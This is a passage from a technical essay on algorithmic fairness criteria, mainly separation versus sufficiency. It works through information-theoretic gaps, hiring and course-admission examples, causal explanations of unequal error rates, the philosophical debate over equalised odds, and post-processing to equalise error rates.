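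The predictor in the last row, with TPRs of 60% and 62%, has a separation gap of about 0.0001 bits and a sufficiency gap of about 0.024 bits, so its decisions contain almost no information about group. It fails separation even though it removes nearly all of the information about group in the outcome.

The stronger reading of a failed check, that the prediction reveals more about group than the outcome does, is right exactly when the separation gap exceeds the sufficiency gap. The separation gap alone gives only an upper limit on how much information about group the predictor added, and the sufficiency gap alone gives an upper limit on how much it removed. A score from ordinary training tends to have a small sufficiency gap, which makes the two readings nearly equivalent. An auditor who has measured only separation can't assume the sufficiency gap is small and should compute both.

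Added information and ITV can have opposite signs, even for 0/1 decisions. The course with 90 places halves the gap in averages, but its decisions carry 0.047 bits about group, compared with 0.024 in the outcomes, because everyone it approves is in group 1. In the graded course, the gap in averages doubles, while the information about group falls from 0.32 bits in the grades to 0.30 in the decisions. The information couldn't have risen there, because separation holds.

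An amount of information in bits is harder to interpret than a difference in approval rates. Hertweck and Räz call the philosophical meaning of the values between perfect fairness and maximal unfairness an open question. The sign of the added information is easier to use than its size.

### Dependence that appears only when the outcome is known

Separation can fail as badly as possible even when the prediction on its own gives no information about group. *A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Hamman and Dutta, 2024) includes an example with two groups of the same size, where half of each group has outcome 1. The model approves the people in group 1 whose outcome is 1 and the people in group 2 whose outcome is 0, and it rejects everybody else, so half of each group is approved. Neither the decision nor the outcome alone gives any information about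 a person's group, but the two together identify it.

The separation gap and the sufficiency gap are both one bit here, while the added information and ITV are both zero. An observer who sees only approval rates would find nothing wrong, even though the model rejected every person in group 2 who deserved approval. The model "added a dependence" in this case only among people with the same outcome, which is the sense that the definition guarantees.

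Hamman and Dutta use partial information decomposition to distinguish such cases. The technique splits the information that two quantities give about a third into the part that only one of them gives, the part that each gives on its own, and the part that requires both together. The separation gap is the part that only the prediction gives plus the part that requires both, and the sufficiency gap is the part that only the outcome gives plus the part that requires both. The part that requires both cancels when we subtract one gap from the other, so the identity above doesn't measure it.

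When base rates are equal, a model that approves everybody in group 1 and nobody in group 2 also has a separation gap of one bit. Its sufficiency gap is zero, and the added information is the full bit, because the prediction reveals group and the outcome does not. Two predictors with the same separation gap can therefore differ as much as possible in how much their decisions reveal about group.

The prediction reveals nothing of its own about group membership if someone who knew only the outcomes, and not the groups, could reproduce each group's approval rate by adding random errors. The predictor with TPRs of 60% and 62% meets this condition, because a TPR of 58.2% and an FPR of 41.8% for everybody would give the same approval rates, 50% and 47%. Its whole separation gap therefore appears only when we know the outcome. The course with 90 places doesn't meet the condition, because no error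 rates shared by both groups could approve 9% of one group and nobody from the other.

Such mixtures also occur in trained models. Hamman and Dutta trained a small neural network to predict income on the Adult data, with gender as the group and a penalty on the sufficiency gap. They reported that actual income carried 0.037 bits of information about gender and the network's predictions carried slightly less, 0.033 bits. The separation check still failed, with a gap of 0.015 bits. About half of that gap, 0.008 bits, was information about gender available only from income and the prediction together. The exact split depends on how the parts are defined, but the total gap does not.

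### The hiring test

Ashurst and colleagues give an example of two predictors that add exactly the same information but treat people very differently. A company wants to predict which applicants will pass a hiring test, and knows only whether each has a maths or a statistics degree. Eighty percent of the men have maths degrees, and 80% of the women have statistics degrees. Maths graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so 50.6% of men and 49.4% of women pass, a gap of 1.2 percentage points.

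In version 1 the company trains with squared error, which is lowest on average when a model gives the true probability. The best model therefore scores maths graduates 0.51 and statistics graduates 0.49. The average scores of men and women then equal their pass rates, so the gap is still 0.012 and ITV is zero.

In version 2 the company counts only right and wrong answers, so the model must predict a pass or a fail. It does best by predicting a pass for every maths graduate and a fail for every statistics graduate. It therefore predicts a pass for 80% of men and 20% of women. The gap is 0.6 and ITV is 0.588.

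Both versions satisfy sufficiency, because we can tell the degree from either prediction, and once we know the degree, gender makes no difference to the test result. Both fail separation. In version 2, among people who pass the test, the model predicts a pass for 81% of men and 21% of women. Among people who fail, it predicts a pass for 79% of men and 19% of women. In version 1, the average score is 0.506 for men who pass and 0.494 for women who pass.

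If there are as many men as women, the outcome carries about 0.0001 bits about gender, while the predictions carry about 0.28 bits in both versions. Someone who sees only a score of 0.51 or 0.49 can guess the applicant's gender correctly 80% of the time, and so can someone who sees only a pass or a fail. Since the sufficiency gap is zero, the separation gap equals the difference between the two amounts, which is about 0.28 bits in both versions.

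Thus an audit that reports the separation gap in bits can't distinguish a model that scores women about one point lower on average from one that rejects four women in five. The gap shows that gender, which enters here through the degree, has affected the predictions, but it doesn't measure how much this harms anyone. Ashurst and colleagues make the same distinction, using separation to show whether the model has introduced a new dependence and ITV to show whether that dependence becomes a larger difference between the groups. If the prediction sets a sum of money, such as an insurance payment, a difference of 0.02 in the score stays small. If it decides who gets an interview, somebody has to turn the score into a yes or a no, and that step can make the difference much larger.

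*Mind the Gap* (Plecko and Bareinboim, 2024) isolates that last step with a more extreme case. A company's past records show that it hired 49% of women and 51% of men, and it knows only applicants' gender. The accurate scores are therefore 0.49 for women and 0.51 for men. With a threshold of 0.5, the company hires every man and no woman, so a gap of 2 points becomes 100. The paper splits the 100 points into 2 that come from the outcome and 98 that come from rounding. For any score, the rounding part is the difference between the groups' averages of decision minus score. In the hiring test, decision minus score is +0.49 for maths graduates and −0.49 for statistics graduates, which averages +0.294 for men and −0.294 for women. The difference between these averages is 0.588, which is all of version 2's ITV. Rounding can also narrow a gap, as it does when everybody's score lies on the same side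 of the threshold.

Ashurst and colleagues note that a company can keep ITV at zero, and so avoid the widening, with a lottery that accepts each applicant with a probability equal to their score, 51% for maths graduates and 49% for statistics graduates. The information about gender also drops back to 0.0001 bits, because the decision is now almost independent of the applicant's degree. The lottery is right 50.02% of the time and version 2's rule 51%, so the company gains less than one percentage point of accuracy by widening the gap between men and women from 1 point to 60.

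## Tracing where the added dependence comes from

When Ashurst and colleagues call a dependence "added", they are comparing the prediction with the outcome. The prediction can't contain more information about group than the features do, because the features are everything the predictor receives, including group if group is an input.

Suppose the features are independent of group once the outcome is known. In the course example, this would mean that completers in both groups have the same mix of grades, work experience and answers on the form, and so do non-completers. Every predictor that uses those features then satisfies separation, however good or bad it is. To see why, write the chance of prediction r for people in group a with outcome y as a sum over the possible features x:

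P(Ŷ = r | Y = y, A = a) = Σₓ P(Ŷ = r | X = x) × P(X = x | Y = y, A = a)

The predictor uses only x, so the first factor doesn't depend on group or outcome. The second factor is the same in every group by assumption. The sum is therefore the same in every group, as separation requires.

If separation fails, the features must contain information about group beyond what the outcome provides, and the predictions must contain some of that information. The separation gap, measured in bits, can't exceed the information that the features give about group once the outcome is known. In the hiring test, for example, the predictions revealed no more about gender than the applicant's degree did.

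Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that unfairness originates in the data and not in the algorithm. They are right that if the features had the same distribution in both groups, no predictor that ignored group could give the groups different approval rates. But the predictor still determines how much of a difference in the features reaches the decisions. For example, a predictor that approves everybody satisfies separation on any data. Removing all trace of group from the features doesn't solve the problem either. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that when base rates differ, features carry no information about the outcome if they have the same distribution in both groups, overall and among people with the same outcome.

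Features can carry information about group without containing anything like a proxy for it. *Beyond Blackwell* (2026) shows with an example that uneven noise is enough. Suppose an entrance test predicts whether an applicant will complete the course and is wrong 10% of the time in both groups. Approving everyone who passes gives a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% in both groups. If the test is instead never wrong in group 1 and wrong 20% of the time in group 2, the TPRs are 100% and 80%, and the FPRs are 0% and 20%. The total number of errors is unchanged if the groups are the same size.

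A course that has only the test result to go on can then satisfy equalised odds only by ignoring it. Let q₁ be the chance of approval after a pass and q₀ the chance after a fail. Completers in group 1 have a chance q₁ of approval, and completers in group 2 have a chance 0.8q₁ + 0.2q₀. Equalised odds requires these chances to be equal, which is true only if q₁ = q₀.

### Outcomes with chance in them

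Separation compares people who had the same outcome but may have had very different chances of it. Under the calibrated score with values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, 45% of group 1's completers had a 90% chance of completing, compared with 14% of group 2's. Most of group 2's completers had a 60% chance. So even when we know that someone completed, knowing their group helps us guess what their chance was.

Baer and colleagues make this argument with causal graphs, in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the typical case, group affects the features, the features affect the outcome, and the prediction depends on the features:

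group → features → outcome

group → features → prediction

Once we know the features, group gives no further information about the prediction. Group and prediction are still related when we fix only the outcome, because the outcome depends partly on chance and we can't recover the features from it exactly. Any prediction that varies with such features, including the best possible score, will fail separation unless two effects happen to cancel exactly. Baer and colleagues think most real problems are like this, because predictions are usually about the future and the features come from the past.

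Their main example is a lender with three pieces of information about each applicant. Hair colour depends on race and has no effect on repayment. Credit rating depends on race and does affect repayment. The loan's interest rate affects repayment and is unrelated to race. A prediction based on any one of the three fails separation, though it would be useful if the check ruled out only hair colour.

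It is surprising that the interest rate fails the separation check, since the rate is unrelated to race. Suppose half of each group gets a low rate. In group 1, 95% of people with a low rate repay and 85% of those with a high rate do. In group 2, whose credit ratings are lower, the figures are 80% and 60%. Among people who repay, 53% of group 1 and 57% of group 2 had a low rate. Among people who don't, the shares are 25% and 33%. This is the same effect as in the coin flips at the start, where two independent quantities became dependent once we knew something they had both influenced.

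Baer and colleagues also work out how to satisfy separation when the outcome is a number. Suppose a person's outcome is their credit rating plus random noise with variance 1. Ratings have mean 10 and variance 4 in group 1, and mean 8 and variance 1 in group 2. The rating is the best prediction for everyone, but it fails separation because, among people with the same outcome, group 1's ratings have a different average and spread from group 2's.

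Their formula for a prediction that satisfies separation uses the share of the outcome's variance that the rating explains, which is 4/5 in group 1 and 1/2 in group 2:

- group 1: (rating − 0.2 × 10) / 0.8, plus random noise with variance 0.75
- group 2: (rating − 0.5 × 8) / 0.5

Two people with a rating of 10 both have an expected outcome of 10. The formula predicts 12 for the one in group 2, and 10 plus random noise for the one in group 1. The noise is necessary because group 1's predictions would otherwise be closer to the true outcomes than group 2's. The average squared error rises from 1 to 2 in both groups. Baer and colleagues compare the added noise to Kurt Vonnegut's story *Harrison Bergeron*, in which the government handicaps able people to make everyone equal.

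They propose a different test, called parity by signal. It compares people who have the same chance of the outcome given all their features and group, rather than people who have the same outcome, and checks whether the prediction still depends on group. The best score always passes, since it is that chance. Nobody knows the true chances in practice, so they suggest substituting a second prediction that we believe to be more accurate. For example, an auditor could compare a model that gives each feature the same weight for everybody with one that fits separate weights for each group.

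### Unequal distributions of risk

The same problem affects decisions made with one threshold. Suppose the course approves everybody whose calibrated score is above 0.5. It approves 93% of completers and 37% of non-completers in group 1, compared with 82% and 22% in group 2. The scores are accurate and the rule is the same for everyone, but more of group 2's applicants are below the threshold.

*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* calls this the problem of infra-marginality. Choosing a threshold is a decision about marginal people, those whose risk is close to it. Error rates average over everyone, including people far from the threshold, so they depend on the distribution of risk in each group. If those distributions differ, using the same threshold for every group usually gives unequal error rates.

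One response is to test the thresholds directly. Baer and colleagues describe a method that Simoiu and colleagues developed in 2017 for police searches. It estimates how likely officers must think it is that someone has contraband before they search them. If that threshold is lower for one race, the officers are treating people with the same risk differently, whatever the error rates are.

But a person's risk is always relative to the features used to estimate it. The lender who read credit files only for group 1 also had accurate scores, given the information used, and the groups' risk distributions differed only because of what the lender chose to read. On the entrance test that is noisier for group 2, that group's scores will be closer to the middle because the test gives less information about its applicants. So when someone explains unequal error rates by unequal risk, the difference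 in risk could come from the people or from the measurements.

### When the outcome causes the features

Baer and colleagues' argument depends on the features causing the outcome. They also give an example in which the outcome causes a feature. A company wants to show an advert for a programming job to programmers, and it predicts who they are from browsing history. The outcome is being a programmer, which is more likely for men in this example. Visiting pinterest.com depends only on gender, and visiting stackexchange.com depends only on being a programmer. A prediction based on stackexchange.com satisfies separation and one based on pinterest.com fails it, which seems right in both cases.

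They then argue that this example is unrealistic, because the company can observe only who clicks on the advert, not who is a programmer. Suppose that 40% of men and 10% of women are programmers, that 80% of programmers and 10% of others visit stackexchange.com, and that 30% of programmers and 5% of others click. If the company shows the advert to everyone who visits the site, it reaches 80% of programmers and 10% of non-programmers of either gender. Among people who would click, though, it reaches 66% of men and 38% of women. The same prediction therefore passes the separation check if the outcome is being a programmer, but fails if the outcome is clicking.

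In other settings the outcome does exist before the features, and we can observe it later. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, consider the diagnosis of pneumonia from chest X-rays. Both the disease and the patient's sex affect the image. They assume that the signs of pneumonia look much the same in men and women and that a model can extract them from the image. Under these assumptions, a model that uses only those signs satisfies separation, so a failed check means that the model is also using parts of the image that reflect sex.

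A model trained in the usual way will do this whenever pneumonia is more common in one sex in the training data, because sex then helps it predict pneumonia. The best predictor on that data therefore fails separation here too. But Makar and D'Amour prove that a model that satisfies separation keeps the same average loss if the link between sex and pneumonia changes, as it might at another hospital, as long as the overall rate of pneumonia and the way patients look on X-rays don't change. Such a change only affects the proportions of men and women among sick patients and among healthy ones. Under separation, the model's average loss is the same for men and women with the same diagnosis, so these proportions don't affect its overall loss. Makar and D'Amour also prove that the most accurate model with this stability satisfies separation.

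They tested this on 21,232 X-ray studies from CheXpert, a public dataset. They removed healthy women from the training data until 90% of the pneumonia patients were women and 90% of the healthy patients were men. Guessing from sex alone would then be right 90% of the time. A standard neural network performed best on test data with the same imbalance, but its performance fell quickly as the link between sex and pneumonia weakened or reversed. Models with smaller violations of equalised odds had more stable losses across six test sets. The imbalance was much larger than most hospitals would have, so the experiment shows that the mechanism exists but not how large its effect usually is.

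Makar and D'Amour say their argument doesn't apply to predicting heart disease from environmental risk factors, because those factors cause the disease. They add that it doesn't apply as it stands to diagnosing heart conditions from an electrocardiogram when the groups are defined by age, because the same condition looks very different in children and adults. I would add predicting repayment and reoffending, the subjects of most disputes about separation, to the first kind of case, because the features there come before the outcome.

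### The loss and the threshold

The sources so far explain why separation fails even for a good score. Ashurst and colleagues also ask when a predictor trained to do as well as possible will widen the gap between groups, so that ITV is positive. Their Theorem 11 answers this for any loss function, including one that simply counts mistakes. It considers a causal graph of the group, features and outcome, and says that all the best predictors can have positive ITV, for some set of probabilities that fits the graph, if and only if at least one feature meets two conditions:

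- it can tell the predictor something about the outcome that the other features don't
- it is statistically connected to group

If no feature meets both conditions, there is a best predictor that uses only features unconnected to group. Its average prediction is the same in every group, so it can't have widened a gap between groups.

Ashurst and colleagues construct examples of the other direction. In one of them, adapted to the course, 60% of applicants in both groups would complete. An entrance test identifies exactly who they are in group 1 but always comes back blank for group 2. To make the fewest mistakes, the course should approve the 60% of group 1 who will complete and everybody in group 2, since an applicant with a blank result has a 60% chance of completing. Approval rates then differ by 40 percentage points even though completion rates are equal. If the completion rate were 40%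 in both groups, the same reasoning would lead the course to reject everyone in group 2.

A course that trained a score with squared error would give 0.6 to everybody with a blank result, and the average scores would be equal. So the choice of loss matters, as it did in the hiring test. An auditor can compute ITV for the score and then for the decisions. If it is near zero for the score and large for the decisions, the threshold widened the gap. But separation failed in both versions of the hiring test, so changing the loss can remove the widened gap without fixing a failed separation check.

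The two conditions are easy to meet because few useful features are unconnected to group. The theorem is therefore more useful for ruling out a problem than for finding one. A developer who knows roughly what causes what can apply it before building anything, but needs data to confirm that the gap will widen.

### A missing group attribute

Theorem 13 covers losses such as squared error and cross-entropy, for which the best prediction is the expected outcome given the features. With such a loss, ITV can be positive for all the best predictors only if two more conditions hold. Group must not be one of the features, and it must tell us something about the outcome that the features don't. The proof takes one line. The average prediction in group a is

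E[Ŷ | a] = E[ E[Y | X] | a ] = E[ E[Y | X, a] | a ] = E[Y | a]

The middle step holds if X includes group, or if group adds no information about the outcome once we know X. In either case, the average prediction in each group equals its average outcome, and ITV is zero. Corollary 14 follows, since with such a loss, including group as a feature removes any incentive to widen the gap.

Ashurst and colleagues illustrate this with a music course in which half of the men and half of the women have high aptitude. Whatever their gender, 95% of high-aptitude students and 5% of the others pass the final test, so the outcome is fair in the sense that half of each gender passes. A model predicts the final result from a biased initial test. All the high-aptitude men pass it, but only 90% of the high-aptitude women do, and 5% of low-aptitude students of either gender pass.

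The best scores under squared error are:

| Initial test | Gender | Score without gender as a feature | Score with gender as a feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | Men | 0.905 | 0.907 |
| Passed | Women | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| Failed | Men | 0.095 | 0.050 |
| Failed | Women | 0.095 | 0.136 |

(The paper prints 0.01 for men who fail the initial test when gender is a feature, but its own probabilities give 0.05.)

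Without gender as a feature, the average score is 0.52 for men and 0.48 for women, because 52.5% of men and 47.5% of women pass the initial test. ITV is therefore 0.04, although there was no gap in the outcomes. A woman who fails the initial test has about a 10% chance of having high aptitude, and a man who fails has no chance, but the model has to give both the same score. With gender as a feature, the average is 0.50 for both and ITV is zero.

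This improves the average but raises the separation gap from about 0.01 bits to 1 bit, the maximum for two groups of equal size. Each of the four scores in the last column belongs to only one gender, so anyone who sees a score can tell whether the person is a man or a woman.

Bits exaggerate the change, since 0.903 and 0.907 are practically the same score. The average scores are more informative:

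| Final test | Men, without gender | Women, without gender | Men, with gender | Women, with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will pass | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Will fail | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.21 |

Including gender barely helped the women who will pass the final test. Their average score is still about 0.07 below that of the men who will pass. The overall gap disappeared because women who will fail now score higher than men who will fail, which offsets the gap among those who will pass. Ashurst and colleagues also point out that women who passed the initial test get a slightly lower score than before, and may reasonably think this unfair. Including gender also doesn't help if the course admits everybody who scores above 0.5. With or without gender as a feature, the course would admit exactly the people who passed the initial test, so the gap in admissions would stay at 5 points.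 The underlying problem is that the initial test is less accurate for women, and a better test would address it.

Ashurst and colleagues tested how often these incentives widen the gap by generating random causal models with six variables, 1,000 that met the conditions of Theorem 11 and 1,000 that met those of Theorem 13. ITV was above 0.01 in 20% of the first set, where the loss counted mistakes, and in 16% of the second, where the best prediction was the expected outcome. Meeting the conditions usually didn't widen the gap noticeably, but it did so often enough to be worth checking. These percentages aren't estimates for real systems, because real features and outcomes aren't random draws.

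### Poor fit and scarce data

Those theorems are about the best possible predictor for the given features. A real model can be worse, and is often worse for some groups than for others. *No-Free-Fairness* (Than, 2026) distinguishes three reasons why a model's errors may differ between groups: the outcome may be harder to predict in one group, there may be too little training data, or the type of model may be too limited to represent the right answer for one group.

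If no model of the chosen type can get the error rate in group 2 below 20%, the two groups can have equal error rates only if group 1's is also at least 20%, however easy group 1 is to predict. A more flexible model might get group 2's error rate below 20%, but more data wouldn't.

Than's result about scarce data is weaker than it sounds. It shows that for any learning method, there is some perfectly solvable problem on which the expected ratio of one group's error to the other's is at least 1/4. (The denominator has a floor so that the ratio doesn't become huge when errors are tiny.) A ratio of 1 means the groups have equal errors, so a lower bound of 1/4 doesn't show that they are unequal.

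Suppose the training data contain 1,900 people from group 1 and 100 from group 2, and the features relate to the outcome differently in the two groups. A single rule that fits group 1 has an error rate of 40% in group 2. A compromise rule would reduce this to 20% but raise the error rate in group 1 by 2 percentage points. The compromise would make 20 fewer mistakes in group 2 and 38 more in group 1, so training produces the rule that fits group 1.

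*The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* recommends fitting a separate model for each group when a feature predicts differently across groups and the labels are accurate. When the data underrepresent a group, the data need to change. The paper cites Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 finding that commercial programs performed poorly at classifying the gender of people with dark skin, possibly because popular datasets contained few such faces.

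### Telling the sources apart

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, work out what to expect from the best possible score under different assumptions about how groups differ. These are the four simplest cases, for a score that doesn't use group:

| How the groups differ | Direction of cause | Separation guaranteed? | Sufficiency guaranteed? |
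|---|---|---|---|
| Different mix of features, but the same features mean the same chance of the outcome | Features cause outcome | No | Yes |
| Same mix of features, but the same features mean different chances | Features cause outcome | No | No |
| Different base rates, but people with the same outcome have the same mix of features | Outcome causes features | Yes | No |
| Same base rates, but people with the same outcome have different features | Outcome causes features | No | No |

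If the score uses group, sufficiency is guaranteed in all four cases and separation in none. Separation is guaranteed only when the score doesn't use group and the features are independent of group given the outcome, which is the case from the start of this section. That guarantee holds for bad scores as well as good ones. So a failed separation check by itself rules out only one of these four explanations.

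To narrow down the source of the added dependence, Pfohl and colleagues suggest reweighting the whole population so that its mix of features matches that of one group, then comparing the model's performance on the reweighted population with its performance on the group. For example, suppose each value of the calibrated score (0.9, 0.6 and 0.1) is a type of applicant, and we approve everyone above 0.5. The TPR is 93% in group 1 and 82% in group 2. If we reweight the whole population to contain the three types in group 2's proportions, its TPR is also 82%, so the difference between the groups came entirely from their mix of applicants. If a difference from group 2 remained after reweighting, group would matter in some way that the features don't capture.

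The same method works when matching on the outcome or the score instead of the features. If matching on the outcome removes the difference, the groups differ only in their base rates. Matching on the score tests sufficiency.

Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Adding race improved predictions of who has public health insurance for nearly every group, and matching the features did not generally explain the differences in performance. Adding race helped less in predicting who earns more than $50,000, and the features explained more of the differences. In the income task, the score violated sufficiency for people in the category "Other". Adding race as a feature didn't fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. Pfohl and colleagues suggest the group may have been too small for the shared model to fit it well.

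The method can't show whether a model is good. Suppose the course approved only applicants with a score of 0.6 and rejected those with 0.9. This bad rule would have a TPR of 48% in group 1 and 68% in group 2. Reweighting would still remove the whole difference, because the rule treats applicants with the same features alike. An auditor who relied on reweighting alone would attribute the gap to the mix of applicants and miss the problem with the rule.

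Poor fit therefore needs a separate check. The auditor can train a more flexible model, add data from the group with the worse results, or fit that group separately, and see whether that group's loss on held-out data goes down. If it does, part of the separation gap may come from the old model and could shrink. If none of these helps, the remaining gap probably comes from the features, and reducing it without making predictions worse would take new information about the people the model predicts badly. These checks require the features and the ability to retrain, which an outside auditor with only a table of predictions, outcomes and groups does not have.

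## Whether to equalise error rates, and what it costs

An auditor who has found a separation gap and traced its cause may be unable to remove it with better data or a better model. The institution can then make the error rates match by applying different rules to different groups. This usually reduces accuracy, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether fairness requires it.

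### The case for equal error rates

Of the people who would complete the course, predictor 1 rejects half in group 2 but only a fifth in group 1. The institution can't know in advance who will complete the course, and this uncertainty harms able applicants from group 2 most. Hardt and colleagues want equalised odds to shift this burden to the institution.

The resulting incentive to collect better data matters most for small groups. A lender that only maximises profit gains little from learning to recognise good borrowers in a group that is 2% of its applicants, so it may reject most of them. Under equalised odds, poor prediction for the 2% would also reduce its profit on the other 98%, because both groups would need the same error rates.

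*Relative notions of fairness*, a later chapter of the textbook that contains *Classification*, adds a long-term reason to care about unequal error rates. If an institution wrongly refuses one group's members more often, its mistakes can help keep that group behind. Jailing someone before trial also harms their family and neighbourhood. The chapter therefore uses the error rate as a rough measure of the burden a system places on a group. It also describes the legal scholar Deborah Hellman's idea that a decision can compound an earlier injustice. If group 2 has lower grades because its schools were worse, a course that selects on grades denies the group a second opportunity because it was denied the first.

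The same chapter says that equal error rates are harder to tie to a moral principle than parity or calibration, and that the two kinds of error don't matter equally. If a court releases people who reoffend, the danger to the public depends on how many there are, not on their group, so the comparison that matters is how often the court wrongly detains people in each group. The case for equal rates is simplest in tasks like face recognition, where nobody is less qualified than anyone else to be recognised correctly.

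### A fair predictor with unequal error rates

*People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) summarises and then replies to an influential objection that the philosopher Brian Hedden published in 2021. In Hedden's example, everyone receives a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above 50%. Each person then tosses their coin once. The prediction seems perfectly fair, because the label contains everything anyone could know about the toss.

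The people are now split between two rooms. In room 1, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have a 10% chance. In room 2, the chances are 60% and 40%. About half the tosses in each room land heads. Among people whose coins land heads, the predictor correctly predicted heads for 90% in room 1 and 60% in room 2. Among people whose coins land tails, it wrongly predicted heads for 10% in room 1 and 40% in room 2. Separation fails badly, although the predictor used the same rule for everyone and made no avoidable mistakes. In Hedden's version of the case, calibration is the only one of the 11 criteria he examined that holds. He concludes that none of the other ten can be a condition that every fair predictor must meet.

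This is the problem of infra-marginality without the complications of real data. To give both rooms the same error rates with the fewest mistakes, we would have to reverse the predictions for a randomly chosen 37.5% of the people in room 1, and this would not improve the predictions for anyone in room 2.

Hinsch (2026) goes further in *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*. He claims that a procedure is non-discriminatory if its predictive values are equal across groups, and that this is the only formal test of procedural fairness. Predictor 1 passes it. Hinsch treats unequal burdens as a matter of distributive justice, which asks whether each person's burden is proportionate and whether society as a whole shares benefits and burdens justly. The coin example also counts against this view. Of the people predicted to toss heads, 90% do so in room 1 and 60% in room 2, so predictions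 that seem perfectly fair would fail Hinsch's test.

### Are people like coins?

Viganò and colleagues accept that the argument works for coins but deny that it applies to most predictions about people. We can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing it a thousand times, but we can't release a defendant a thousand times to see how often they reoffend, so we look at what similar defendants did. COMPAS and nearly every other predictor that learns from data work this way.

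Viganò and colleagues argue that this difference matters morally because people have a claim to be treated as individuals. Suppose one car insurer sets a driver's premium from that driver's own record, while another sets it from the records of other people of the same age and gender, so the driver pays for what strangers did. They think the second practice is wrong unless something outweighs it, as when an emergency doctor uses statistics about other patients to save a life. Usually the justification is that the predictions benefit people overall. They suggest that this benefit may not be enough unless the harm from mistakes is also proportionate across groups, and that equalised odds might ensure this.

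The reply shows that Hedden's example doesn't settle what fairness requires of COMPAS, but it doesn't show that fairness requires equal error rates. Viganò and colleagues say they don't know which criterion makes the harm proportionate. The claim to individual treatment is also disputed. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer, whom they discuss, argues that even evidence about one person depends on generalisations. The insurer that uses only a driver's own record still assumes that people who drove badly in the past will do so again.

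Before a coin toss, there is also no fact about who is a "heads person", so nobody can complain that the predictor failed to recognise them as one. A patient who already has pneumonia, or a defendant who is already innocent or guilty, has grounds for that kind of complaint. If innocent people in one group face a higher risk of conviction than innocent people in another, it is little comfort to them that the evidence was accurate on average. Completing a course is an intermediate case, because an applicant may have the ability now, but whether they complete also depends on events nobody can foresee.

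*Fair Equality of Chances* connects the two positions through the principle that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal outcomes should have equal prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their group. If completing the course is what justifies giving someone a place, then completers in every group should have the same chance of a place, which leads to separation. If the decision is what justifies unequal outcomes, then people who received the same decision should have the same chance of a good outcome, which leads to sufficiency. For example, if admitted students had to give up their jobs, it would matter to them that admission meant the same chance of completing in either group.

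Calibration has critics too. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* notes that we don't usually consider a hiring process unfairly biased merely because it isn't calibrated, and argues that we have no reason to judge algorithms differently. It therefore leaves open the option of correcting unequal false positive rates afterwards. Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, thinks the whole dispute focuses on the wrong thing, because an algorithm's statistical properties are only loosely connected to what happens to people. He would assess harm by looking at the organisation that uses the algorithm and the politics around it.

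### When to act on a failed check

Someone who accepts the coin argument still has reason to investigate a failed separation check. The developer may have ignored useful information, the model may fit one group badly, or the threshold may be stricter for one group. These are faults whether or not one accepts the argument. If the investigation finds none of them, a follower of Hedden would leave the predictor alone. Someone who thinks institutions should bear the consequences of their own uncertainty would still want to act, especially if the mistakes deny people something important and the group has suffered injustice before. Hardt and colleagues take a middle position, treating a failed check as a reason for closer scrutiny but not as proof of unfairness.

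Both would support collecting better information if it helps, but it doesn't always help. *Relative notions of fairness* describes a hypothetical world where borrowers default mainly because they lose their jobs, one group has less secure jobs, and nobody can predict layoffs. No amount of data will make the error rates equal there. The lender could use a more lenient threshold for that group and absorb the losses, unless they would put it out of business. If the error rates are far apart and nothing reduces the difference, the chapter suggests that the institution should perhaps stop making these decisions by prediction.

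### Equalising the rates after training

Hardt and colleagues give a method for satisfying equalised odds without retraining the model. It needs only each person's prediction and group, plus the predictor's error rates on people with known outcomes. Methods that adjust finished predictions in this way are called post-processing.

Suppose the course has only Predictor 1's decisions. For each group, it can choose the chance that an applicant the predictor approves gets a place, and the chance that an applicant it rejects gets one. In group 1, following the decisions gives an FPR of 20% and a TPR of 80%. Admitting nobody gives 0% and 0%, admitting everybody gives 100% and 100%, and reversing every decision gives 80% and 20%. On the axes of an ROC curve, these four points are the corners of a four-sided region, and the course can reach any point inside it by using lotteries.

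Group 2's region has corners at (0%, 0%), (5.9%, 50%), (100%, 100%) and (94.1%, 50%). Equalised odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so the course has to choose a point where the two regions overlap. The best point depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If both kinds are equally bad, the best point is where the upper edges of the regions cross.

To find it, let the course keep a random share k of group 1's approvals and approve a random share s of group 2's rejections. Group 1's TPR is then 0.8k and its FPR is 0.2k, so its TPR is four times its FPR. Group 2's TPR is 0.5 + 0.5s and its FPR is 0.059 + 0.941s. For group 2 to have the same ratio,

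0.5 + 0.5s = 4 × (0.059 + 0.941s)

which gives s = 0.08. Both groups then have a TPR of 54% and an FPR of 13.5%, and k is 0.68.

| | Predictor 1 | Predictor 1 after post-processing | Predictor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR, group 1 and group 2 | 80%, 50% | 54%, 54% | 80%, 80% |
| FPR, group 1 and group 2 | 20%, 5.9% | 13.5%, 13.5% | 20%, 20% |
| Completers admitted, group 1 | 400 | 270 | 400 |
| Completers admitted, group 2 | 160 | 173 | 256 |
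| Error rate | 20% | 26.8% | 20% |

The repair takes places away from 130 people in group 1 who would complete the course and gives places to 13 such people in group 2. Critics call this levelling down. It happens because the only information the course has about group 2's 800 rejected applicants is that 20% of them would complete. Admitting more of them would mean admitting, on average, four people who won't complete for every one who will. Taking places away from group 1 at random brings the rates together with fewer errors.

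This is clearer when only TPR has to be equal. If both mistakes are equally bad, the solution with the lowest expected loss leaves group 2's decisions unchanged and rejects 37.5% of group 1's approved applicants at random, which gives an error rate of 25.6%. If rejecting someone who would complete the course is twice as bad as admitting someone who wouldn't, the lowest-loss solution instead raises group 2's TPR to 80% by admitting 60% of its rejected applicants at random. An institution that wants to help the worse-off group has to reflect that aim in how it weighs the two mistakes, because equal rates alone don't guarantee it.

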